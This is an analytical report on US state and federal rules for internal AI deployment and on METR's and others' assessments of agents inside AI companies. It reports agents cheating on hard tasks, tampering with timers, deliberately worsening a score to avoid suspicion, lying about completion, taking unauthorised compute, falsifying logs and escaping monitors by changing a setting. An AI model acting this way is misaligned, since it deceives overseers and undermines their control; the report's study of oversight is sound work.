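The research fleet is the strongest candidate for "extensive use." In ordinary English, "extensive" describes amount or reach, and the fleet uses 30 times as much computing as the office assistant. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally, which counts against a reading based only on the number of employees. The office assistant could also qualify because it reaches most of the company.

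The monitoring agent is the hardest case. It could disable the software that watches every other agent, yet with two users and one running copy, few people would call its use extensive. The law's wording depends on how much a company uses a model, which can be a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

The word "extensively" limits only the review before use, which narrows this gap. The quarterly summaries and the duty to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use have no such threshold. The company should therefore assess the monitoring agent at some point, but it might do so only after the agent has started work.

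Timing is also a problem for the research fleet. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can pass gradually from experiment to routine use without a clear moment of deployment. If the fleet starts with 625 agents and doubles every week, it reaches 10,000 after four weeks, though there may never have been one specific decision to use the model extensively. A company could solve this by promising a review before the fleet exceeds 1,000 agents or before any agent gets permission to change monitoring software, but the law leaves that choice to the company.

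A numeric limit is easier to correct than an undefined word, although a limit of 1,000 agents might be outdated within a year and a company could avoid it by running 999. A regulator can update the number, but a company that has chosen a convenient meaning for a vague word can keep it until a court disagrees.

### What a quarterly summary can show

Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict access to staff who need them.

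The word "any" makes it somewhat unclear what a company must do if it assessed nothing that quarter. The framework should keep that from happening by committing the company to make assessments, but the law does not say how often, or which models each summary must list.

Suppose a company writes that it ran 100,000 agent sessions, that its monitor flagged 30 attempts to get around controls, that none succeeded, and that the risk is therefore low. The office learns that the company has a monitor and that its agents sometimes misbehave. If the company reports 90 attempts in the same number of sessions in its next summary, the office can see that something has changed. It can also compare the company with its competitors and check the dated statement against any later incident.

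But the office cannot tell how many attempts the monitor missed. There were about 33 attempts in total if the monitor catches 90% of them and about 300 if it catches 10%, and the summary would look the same in both cases. To distinguish them, the office would need the monitor's test results and a sample of the sessions, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand either. Kwon and Casper find no independent means of verification in either state law.

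The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban should do more to deter a company from inventing results than from leaving out an internal model.

### Incidents that need not be reported

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

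The definition of an incident is much narrower than these deadlines suggest. Three of its four categories require serious harm:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in evaluations designed to elicit it. Under these categories, a thief could copy an unreleased model without triggering a report if nobody got hurt and the theft did not lead to a catastrophe. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to the bill narrowed some incident categories to cases of actual harm.

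Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. LawAI, a research institute, agrees that the attack does not fit this definition's three categories based on harm, and thinks it possible but doubtful that it fits the fourth.

There is a reasonable case that the fourth category applies. The exclusion for evaluations might not cover ExploitGym, which measured hacking ability and was not designed to make models deceive OpenAI. OpenAI also concluded afterwards that autonomous agents could attack hardened production systems, which is some evidence of increased risk. But the category requires deception, and an agent can break through a network restriction without misleading anyone. Snow's answer is defensible, though it shows a weakness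 in a law meant to warn the state early.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed the original, broader bill in 2024, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web).

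### Protection for employees who report risks

Employees may be the only people who know that a summary leaves something out. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

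Large developers must also provide an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. They must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates, and share concerns and responses each quarter with officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the complaint. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way even without the report.

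The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. According to the Assembly analysis, contractors lost protection altogether.

An engineer who speeds up training runs might notice that agents have been switching off their own logs. Risk is not part of the engineer's job, so SB 53's whistleblower protection probably would not apply. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a violation, such as a breach of the company's framework if it promised to keep those logs. Without such a promise, the engineer might have found a serious danger but no violation to report. A broader definition of covered employees would help most with internal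 systems, since the people who see them daily are often researchers and engineers rather than safety staff.

### How New York's law differs

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

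The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) copies California's definition of "deploy", its reference to extensive use and its incident categories. It differs mainly in how the state learns about developers and how quickly it hears from them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Federal bill of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not enacted |
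| Information on internal use | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Code, data and weights on request |
| Deadline for most serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | None |
| Register of large developers | No | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | No |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | At least $1 million per day |

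OpenAI linked its tests to the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July. If the break-in had counted as a critical safety incident, California's deadline for reporting it would have been 4 August. New York's would have been 23 July if OpenAI had enough facts by 20 July to believe that such an incident had occurred.

A large developer must file a disclosure statement with an office in New York's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if important details change. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not its models, so the office would not learn from it which internal systems to ask about. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small amount for a company with revenue above $500 million.

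New York's office, unlike California's, can make rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. It could use that power to define "extensively" or to require an inventory of internal models with each summary.

The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A model trained and used only by staff in San Francisco would fall outside it. If one engineer in New York started using the same model, the developer would struggle to argue that it was not operating there in part.

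### A federal ban that stops at the company's door

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. No one could deploy a system without meeting these duties.

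The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not stop a company that refused to cooperate with the programme from using a model internally. It also would not stop a developer from releasing a model that performed badly in the tests, because the developer would only have to take part and supply the material.

The bill's fine of at least $1 million a day applies to developers that refuse to take part as well as those that break the ban. Kwon and Casper therefore go too far in concluding that the bill has no enforcement mechanism for systems used only inside a company. A company that withheld the weights of an internal model for 90 days would owe at least $90 million, if its internal use counted as use in interstate or foreign commerce.

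Their objection about detection is stronger. The department could not request the weights of a model it had never heard of, and the bill does not require regular reports on internal systems. California's summaries might reveal that such a model exists, but they do not give the state the model's data. A law that combined California's summaries with the bill's power to request weights would let a regulator learn about a model and then test it.

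A more recent bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes closer to this combination. It would require frameworks to cover the decision whether to use a model internally, without the qualifier "extensively". It would also require summaries of internal risk every three months. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, give it access to unredacted records and systems, and accept its reports at least every six months. Those reports would cover internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict internal use that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

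The bill also removes the requirement of death or injury for theft of weights and loss of control, either of which developers would have to report within 72 hours. The July break-in would probably count as a loss of control, although the bill does not define the term. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July and lists no later action.

### California's first year

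A developer that followed the default schedule from the start of 2026 would have sent California three summaries by early October. No summaries appear to be public, nor does the number the state has received. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual anonymized reports on critical safety incidents, but the law does not require these reports to cover the summaries. Outsiders may therefore never learn whether every large developer has filed.

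California appears to have taken no public enforcement action under SB 53, including over the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the leading developers, so the prospect of a public lawsuit may matter more to them than the fine.

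*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53's basic approach. It argues that governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they act too late. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards while producing evidence for later laws. The report recommends that California strengthen its evaluation capacity, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also identifies early choices that could shape the law for years, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

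The report describes the law as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. The text gives them little power to do so for internal use, because the state receives a summary but has no right to the underlying data. The recommendation on evaluation would address this only if evaluators could examine internal systems. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including one to Anthropic and another to the state office that receives the summaries.

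On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two new laws will set standards for AI auditors, but Moses notes that neither requires a developer to hire one.

On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations, which would go much further. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and widen incident reporting. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build its own successors. Testing during training would cover models that no customer ever uses. These are still proposals,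 and Moses notes that new California laws usually take effect the following January unless they pass with special urgency.

### Threats of federal pre-emption

Federal law could override the state laws before they change. Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. Roll Call (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft bill proposed in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would block for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thought this wording could cover the states' frontier developer laws. Illinois has now enacted such a law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

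The draft's distinction between development and use would be hard to apply to a research agent. California could argue that the quarterly summaries it receives concern "internal use" and are therefore still allowed. The developer could reply that an agent writing training code is developing a model, so the state may not regulate it. If the developer won, the state might still receive summaries about an office assistant but lose those about the agents building the next model.

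## METR's assessment of agents inside four companies

California's officials receive summaries of internal risk but have no right to the models or data behind them. METR, a non-profit, obtained much of that material from four companies by agreement. In a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI agents. In its first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May, METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have set up a small unauthorised operation, but could not have protected it from a determined effort to shut it down.

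### Assessing a company instead of a model

An entity-based assessment examines a company's systems and practices over a given period, rather than testing one model before its release. Assessors repeat it at intervals, whether or not the company has released anything.

Suppose a company starts using new models internally in January, April and July, each more capable than the last, and releases only the July model, in September. A release test would cover only the July model, two months after staff began using it. Entity-based assessments in March and September would cover both the July model and the January model, the latter while staff were still using it. But if each assessment covered only the most capable model at the time, they would miss the April model, which the July model had replaced by September.

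The two approaches also measure different things. A release test can show how skilled a model is and how it tends to behave, but the damage it could do inside a company also depends on its permissions and who monitors it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by a careers advice organisation that covers AI risk, argues that testing only the model therefore misses a third of the problem.

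METR had been moving towards this approach for more than a year. Its January 2025 article *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* urged developers to publish their plans for managing risks from internal use and to protect whistleblowers better. In November 2025, METR's *Progress Report* set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company "as an entity", then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

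### How the pilot worked

Each company gave METR access to its models with their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes as it works. Each also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, internal use and monitoring, and about the company's pace of progress. METR also used published research, companies' system cards and its own tests of public models.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. According to METR, it sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. METR made small changes in response to their comments.

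METR assessed whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Means are the harmful actions agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

### Means: strong engineers, poor strategists

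METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents as doing significant engineering work inside the companies. The agents did best where progress is easy to check, as in finding software flaws or making code faster. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, agents must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They completed some of these tasks that would take a person weeks.

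The agents did much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. David Rein, the METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring, wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past it. Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance at telling the effective strategies from the ineffective ones.

That is useful evidence of a weakness, but 32 items is a small test. A model that guessed independently on each strategy would get between 11 and 21 right about 95% of the time. A model able to judge 60% of strategies correctly would typically score 19, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The test also covered only one company's defences, and a model that fails to recognise a good plan on paper might still find one by trial and error.

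Agents also made obvious mistakes when they tried to conceal sabotage, such as giving incoherent justifications. They showed the same weakness in work unrelated to sabotage. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs.

### Motive: finishing the task at any cost

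METR looked for evidence of motive in incidents it collected from system cards, its own tests and private reports by the companies. It rated each incident for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed, and for deceptiveness, which is what the agent did to avoid detection.

Agents often did both when a task was hard. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. An agent that was supposed to speed up a program tampered with the timer. A model that had obtained the answer key to its test made its answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might look suspicious.

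The 80% figure does not describe ordinary work. Companies report far less cheating in their system cards, and 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to the difficulty of the tasks. OpenAI's tests support this explanation. GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor. A company whose agents mostly do routine work might therefore see little cheating until it gives them harder problems.

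The connection with rogue deployments is computing power. Agents usually have a limited computing budget, so an agent that runs out before it finishes has a reason to find more. Opus 4.6 was once told to reach an older model through a particular account, but the account had no credit left. After noting that the scoring checked only the output, it found someone on the internet offering a free model and used that instead.

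METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment or to benchmarks meant to measure a model's tendencies. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It found a narrower motive, which was to finish the task at hand. An agent that takes extra computing power for one task may have no reason to keep it afterwards. But the company would still have agents running without its knowledge, and the next task could give them the same reason to take more.

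### Opportunity: incomplete monitoring

The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and their coverage was incomplete. Rein, playing a misaligned model, disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. METR found that the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also read Rein's notes and brainstorming.

METR tested the companies' models without written reasoning on four benchmarks and reviewed information about their architecture. It concluded that no company's most capable model could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. A model planning a difficult attack would need such reasoning, so it would probably leave its plan where a monitor could read it. That protection would weaken if training taught models to write innocent-looking reasoning. To judge whether this had happened,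 METR had to rely partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

Even a weak monitor has a good chance of catching a long operation. Suppose it has a 2% chance of detecting any one suspicious action. An agent that takes ten such actions has an 18% chance of getting caught (1 − 0.98^10), and one that takes 100 has an 87% chance. This calculation assumes a separate 2% chance of detection for each action, so it would not hold for an agent that stayed in a part of the system the monitor does not cover.

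Rein expected Anthropic to catch a misaligned Claude within a few days, or weeks at most. By then the model might have planted flaws to make later sabotage easier, though Rein thought the company would find and undo most of the damage. Some barriers do not depend on monitoring. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to model weights, so an agent acting with one employee's permissions could not simply copy them.

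### Small deployments but not robust ones

METR judged that agents at all four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also judged that they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR was assessing what agents could have done in February and March 2026, and was not reporting that anyone had found a rogue deployment.

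The reassuring part of METR's assessment depends on the company starting an investigation and deciding that a shutdown is a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, which would make a slow response less likely to work.

OpenAI's experience that summer fits both parts of the conclusion fairly well. Staff had started the test in which the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in were running, so the agents were not strictly a rogue deployment. But they broke rules to finish hard tasks, as METR had described, and went weeks without a determined investigation. Once OpenAI connected the tests with the break-in, it was able to stop them.

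### What the pilot left out

The pilot's own scope was limited, first by the choice of models. METR defined these as the most capable internal models "at the time of assessment". Anthropic staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February, for 21 of the 29 days in the assessment window, but 80,000 Hours notes that METR does not disclose whether it tested that model. If Anthropic had provided its best model on 17 February, it could have met METR's definition with one weaker than Mythos Preview.

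"Most capable" can also mean different things. Suppose a company has a general model that scores 80 on research tasks and 60 on hacking, and a specialised model that scores 40 on research and 90 on hacking. The general model has the higher average, but the specialised one may be more dangerous. A third model might be weaker at everything but have the broadest permissions. An assessor would need the developer's full inventory to choose between them.

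The assessment also covered a limited set of risks. METR's announcement of the report, reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, describes its subject as AI agents "intentionally causing harm within an AI company". A company could appear safe from that risk and still be vulnerable to theft of its model weights or to an executive misusing an unrestricted model. The report also covers only four developers, so it cannot support conclusions about the rest of the industry.

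Much of the evidence on internal use and monitoring came from the companies themselves. METR could test a model's hacking skill directly, but it could not learn from testing how many agents a company was running or what share of their work the company monitored. Rein's exercise provided a check from inside Anthropic. An Anthropic employee had initiated it separately from the pilot, and the other three companies had not yet had an equivalent. The evidence about their safeguards was therefore weaker, even though the conclusion applied to all four.

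Ajeya Cotra, who led the pilot with Hjalmar Wijk, later wrote in a personal capacity that companies' public safety claims are too general to verify or disprove (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). For instance, a claim that a company monitors "most" agent activity would be true whether it monitored 51% or 99% of it.

### The terms METR accepted

Any company could leave the pilot silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. The public therefore cannot tell whether other companies, possibly those with the worst safeguards, started the pilot and withdrew after seeing their results. There is no evidence that this happened, but the option to leave gave every participant a way to put pressure on METR.

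Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only when it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective decision. Some interesting supporting details were removed without telling readers. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, so a regulator could not easily tell from the report which of them most needed to improve.

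METR says it made these choices because it needed good working relationships. The pilot had no template, and the companies' staff put considerable effort into it. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval, but the pilot's agreements gave no company the right to block the industry-wide report. METR acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

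A reader commented on METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which is a fair description of voluntary access. METR has some protection from commercial pressure because it is funded mainly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies, and it could not have carried out the pilot without their cooperation.

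These terms affect the two parts of the conclusion differently. The finding that small rogue deployments were plausible at all four companies is more credible because it was unwelcome to the participants and remained in the report even though they had several ways to soften it. The finding that agents could not make such deployments robust is less certain, because the report may omit a detail about a serious weakness in monitoring that would count against it. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement on that.

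Partly in response to this problem, Cotra later argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones. Competitors could also learn from the details, which they rarely share in private. By that standard, the pilot fell short wherever a company removed supporting evidence, though it still gave outsiders far more information than they had before.

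### No second round by early December

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second report covering several companies appears to have come out by 5 December. METR's *Updates* page lists only work on single companies since the pilot, but it also omits the May report, so the lack of a second report there is weak evidence that none exists. METR's home page features an assessment of Anthropic but no new cross-company report. Funding is unlikely to be the obstacle, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

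METR has instead studied individual companies in more depth, as in its August investigation at OpenAI. Its assessment of AI R&D at Anthropic used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The assessment addressed a narrower question than the pilot and did not compare Anthropic with Google, Meta or OpenAI.

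The terms have varied since the pilot, not always in METR's favour. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of that report, under an agreement that let the company veto publication. They began the review before Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and they expected different terms in future.

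| METR's work | Companies covered | Companies' control over the text | What readers learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Could redact or anonymise their own non-public information, or leave before approving its use | Only those that METR considered highly relevant |
| Review of misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic | Could redact any part or veto publication | Anthropic made none |
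| Assessment of AI R&D, November 2026 | Anthropic | Could redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether METR's findings depended on them |

The November terms were better for readers than the pilot's because they gave METR an explicit right to disclose that redactions affected its evidence. But Anthropic still redacted most of the key evidence.

The pilot's findings about means quickly became outdated. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's AI R&D in February to about a quarter in August. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Another round of the pilot would need harder tests than the first to establish whether agents still lack the strategic skill that limited them in March.

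## Embedded assessments and the White House accord

METR's spring pilot relied largely on companies' own accounts of how they used and monitored their agents. An embedded assessment reduces that reliance by giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually from a desk in its offices. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access in September 2026. OpenAI agreed narrower terms with four organisations in November. Six companies have also promised the White House they will hire outside auditors, though it is unclear whether those auditors will examine internal use.

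### The September pledges

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved, so no release test was due for it.

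In three weeks inside Anthropic in March, METR found two flaws in the company's monitoring that an evaluator who could only send questions to the model would have missed. Anthropic's monitors read an agent's activity only if the software labelled it as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing a single setting removed the label, and the agent then mostly escaped monitoring. METR called this first flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The monitors also missed the work of subagents, which are agents started by another agent.

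Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first pledge on 12 September, in an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed embedded evaluators as a way to verify a slowdown. Anthropic's evaluators would have continuing access, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk teams. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

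The same day, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

By early December, Anthropic had announced employee-like access for a METR team, and OpenAI had signed its four agreements. No comparable agreement at Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI appears to be public.

### GovAI's seven design questions

Nine days after the pledges, Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, published a design for embedded assessments. It sets out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle.

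| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Any of the developer's systems and practices | At least agent monitoring, agent permissions and security, and model alignment |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as staff who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, or continuously | Continuously |
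| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | Until continuous work is feasible, on a schedule and after set events |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree them in advance; the developer must give reasons for refusing access |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
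| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, a board-level body, or a government | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body; later also a government, if other routes fail |

The argument for a continuous presence is that developers change their models, tools and monitors too often for the findings of a single visit to stay accurate. Other industries already work this way. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. But qualified AI evaluators are scarce, and people who spend years in a company's offices may lose their independence.

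Each alternative leaves a gap. A company that knows the date of a visit can prepare for it, while an unannounced visit is hard to arrange when evaluators need vetting and company laptops. Reviews triggered by specified events, such as a large jump in capability, depend on the developer to report the event, since outsiders usually cannot see it.

Access to staff may matter more than access to files. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that having a million documents can be no more useful to an auditor than having none. Engineers can tell an auditor which documents matter and describe practices that nobody wrote down.

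### The three minimum areas

Assessing agent monitoring means checking what the monitors cover, how accurate they are and what happens after an alert. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, but Charnock and colleagues point out that high coverage of one kind of activity can hide gaps elsewhere, such as the July cybersecurity tests. Records can also be wrong or incomplete. During the Hugging Face incident, agents learned to falsify the log of their own commands, which affected about 7% of the transcripts investigators reviewed. About 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. As for alerts, Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring.

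Permissions and security controls limit the damage when monitoring fails. Evaluators could tell a capable model to break out of one of the company's real sandboxes, then measure how long the escape goes unnoticed. They could also check whether agents can obtain passwords or computing power that their tasks do not require. Anthropic reports that it sandboxes only some of its internal agents, so evaluators would need to ask what the others can access. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tried this. Developers may resist because details of a sandbox would also help an attacker.

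The third area is alignment, which evaluators would study during training and internal use as well as in the finished model. In one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, the share of reasoning that mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. Such signs can later disappear from the written reasoning while the tendency remains, which makes the finished model look safer than it is. A company's own tests can also miss problems. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in an experimental model called Hacker-Opus, although the model readily took part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

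These three areas are a minimum for risks from internal AI use. They do not include protecting model weights from theft, which Charnock and colleagues list as a possible extension. A company could therefore do well on an assessment limited to these areas even if its unreleased models were easy to steal.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 22 September, OpenAI described the outside work it wanted. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the document names four areas and seven principles. One area is the review of safety cases, expressly including those for internal deployment as well as training, evaluation and external deployment. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the conditions in a safety case. Another area is testing whether safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them.

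OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the four assessors on 16 November. The table lists the subject of each assessment and the assessor's access. It is based on the assessors' statements and on the passages of the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | At first, selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and some researchers |
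| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | The internal workings of models |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitors, agreed provisionally | Checkpoints, records of training and evaluation, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce: six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models, at least one of them internal only, with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |

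A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. With several checkpoints, an assessor can see when a tendency first appeared and look for the training data that caused it.

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, so it can follow up on surprises. But its alignment assessment covers only that run, so it would not include a more deceptive model produced by a smaller one.

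Goodfire's role differs from that of the other three. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less assurance than an assessment written for them.

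Apollo plans two public reports, one on the incentives that training creates and the other on safety tests, internal use and how easily anyone could detect a model working against its developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

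Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has editorial control of its report, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that its agreement bars it from publishing results about internal-only models. For internal systems, this restriction matters more than any redaction. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests miss deception in one released model and one internal model, the public report could describe only the released one, even if the internal model were far more deceptive and thousands of agents were running on it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

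### How Apollo tests a safety claim

OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model's safety that evidence can test. The claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions, and its limits. OpenAI's safety cases combine such claims into one argument.

Apollo Research will assess four claims about subversion, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as models undermining their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

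The claim about internal use is absolute, so one confirmed attempt would refute it. Supporting it is much harder, because assessors would need to know which internal activity OpenAI records, examine the cases its monitors flagged, and search the remaining records for attempts the monitors missed.

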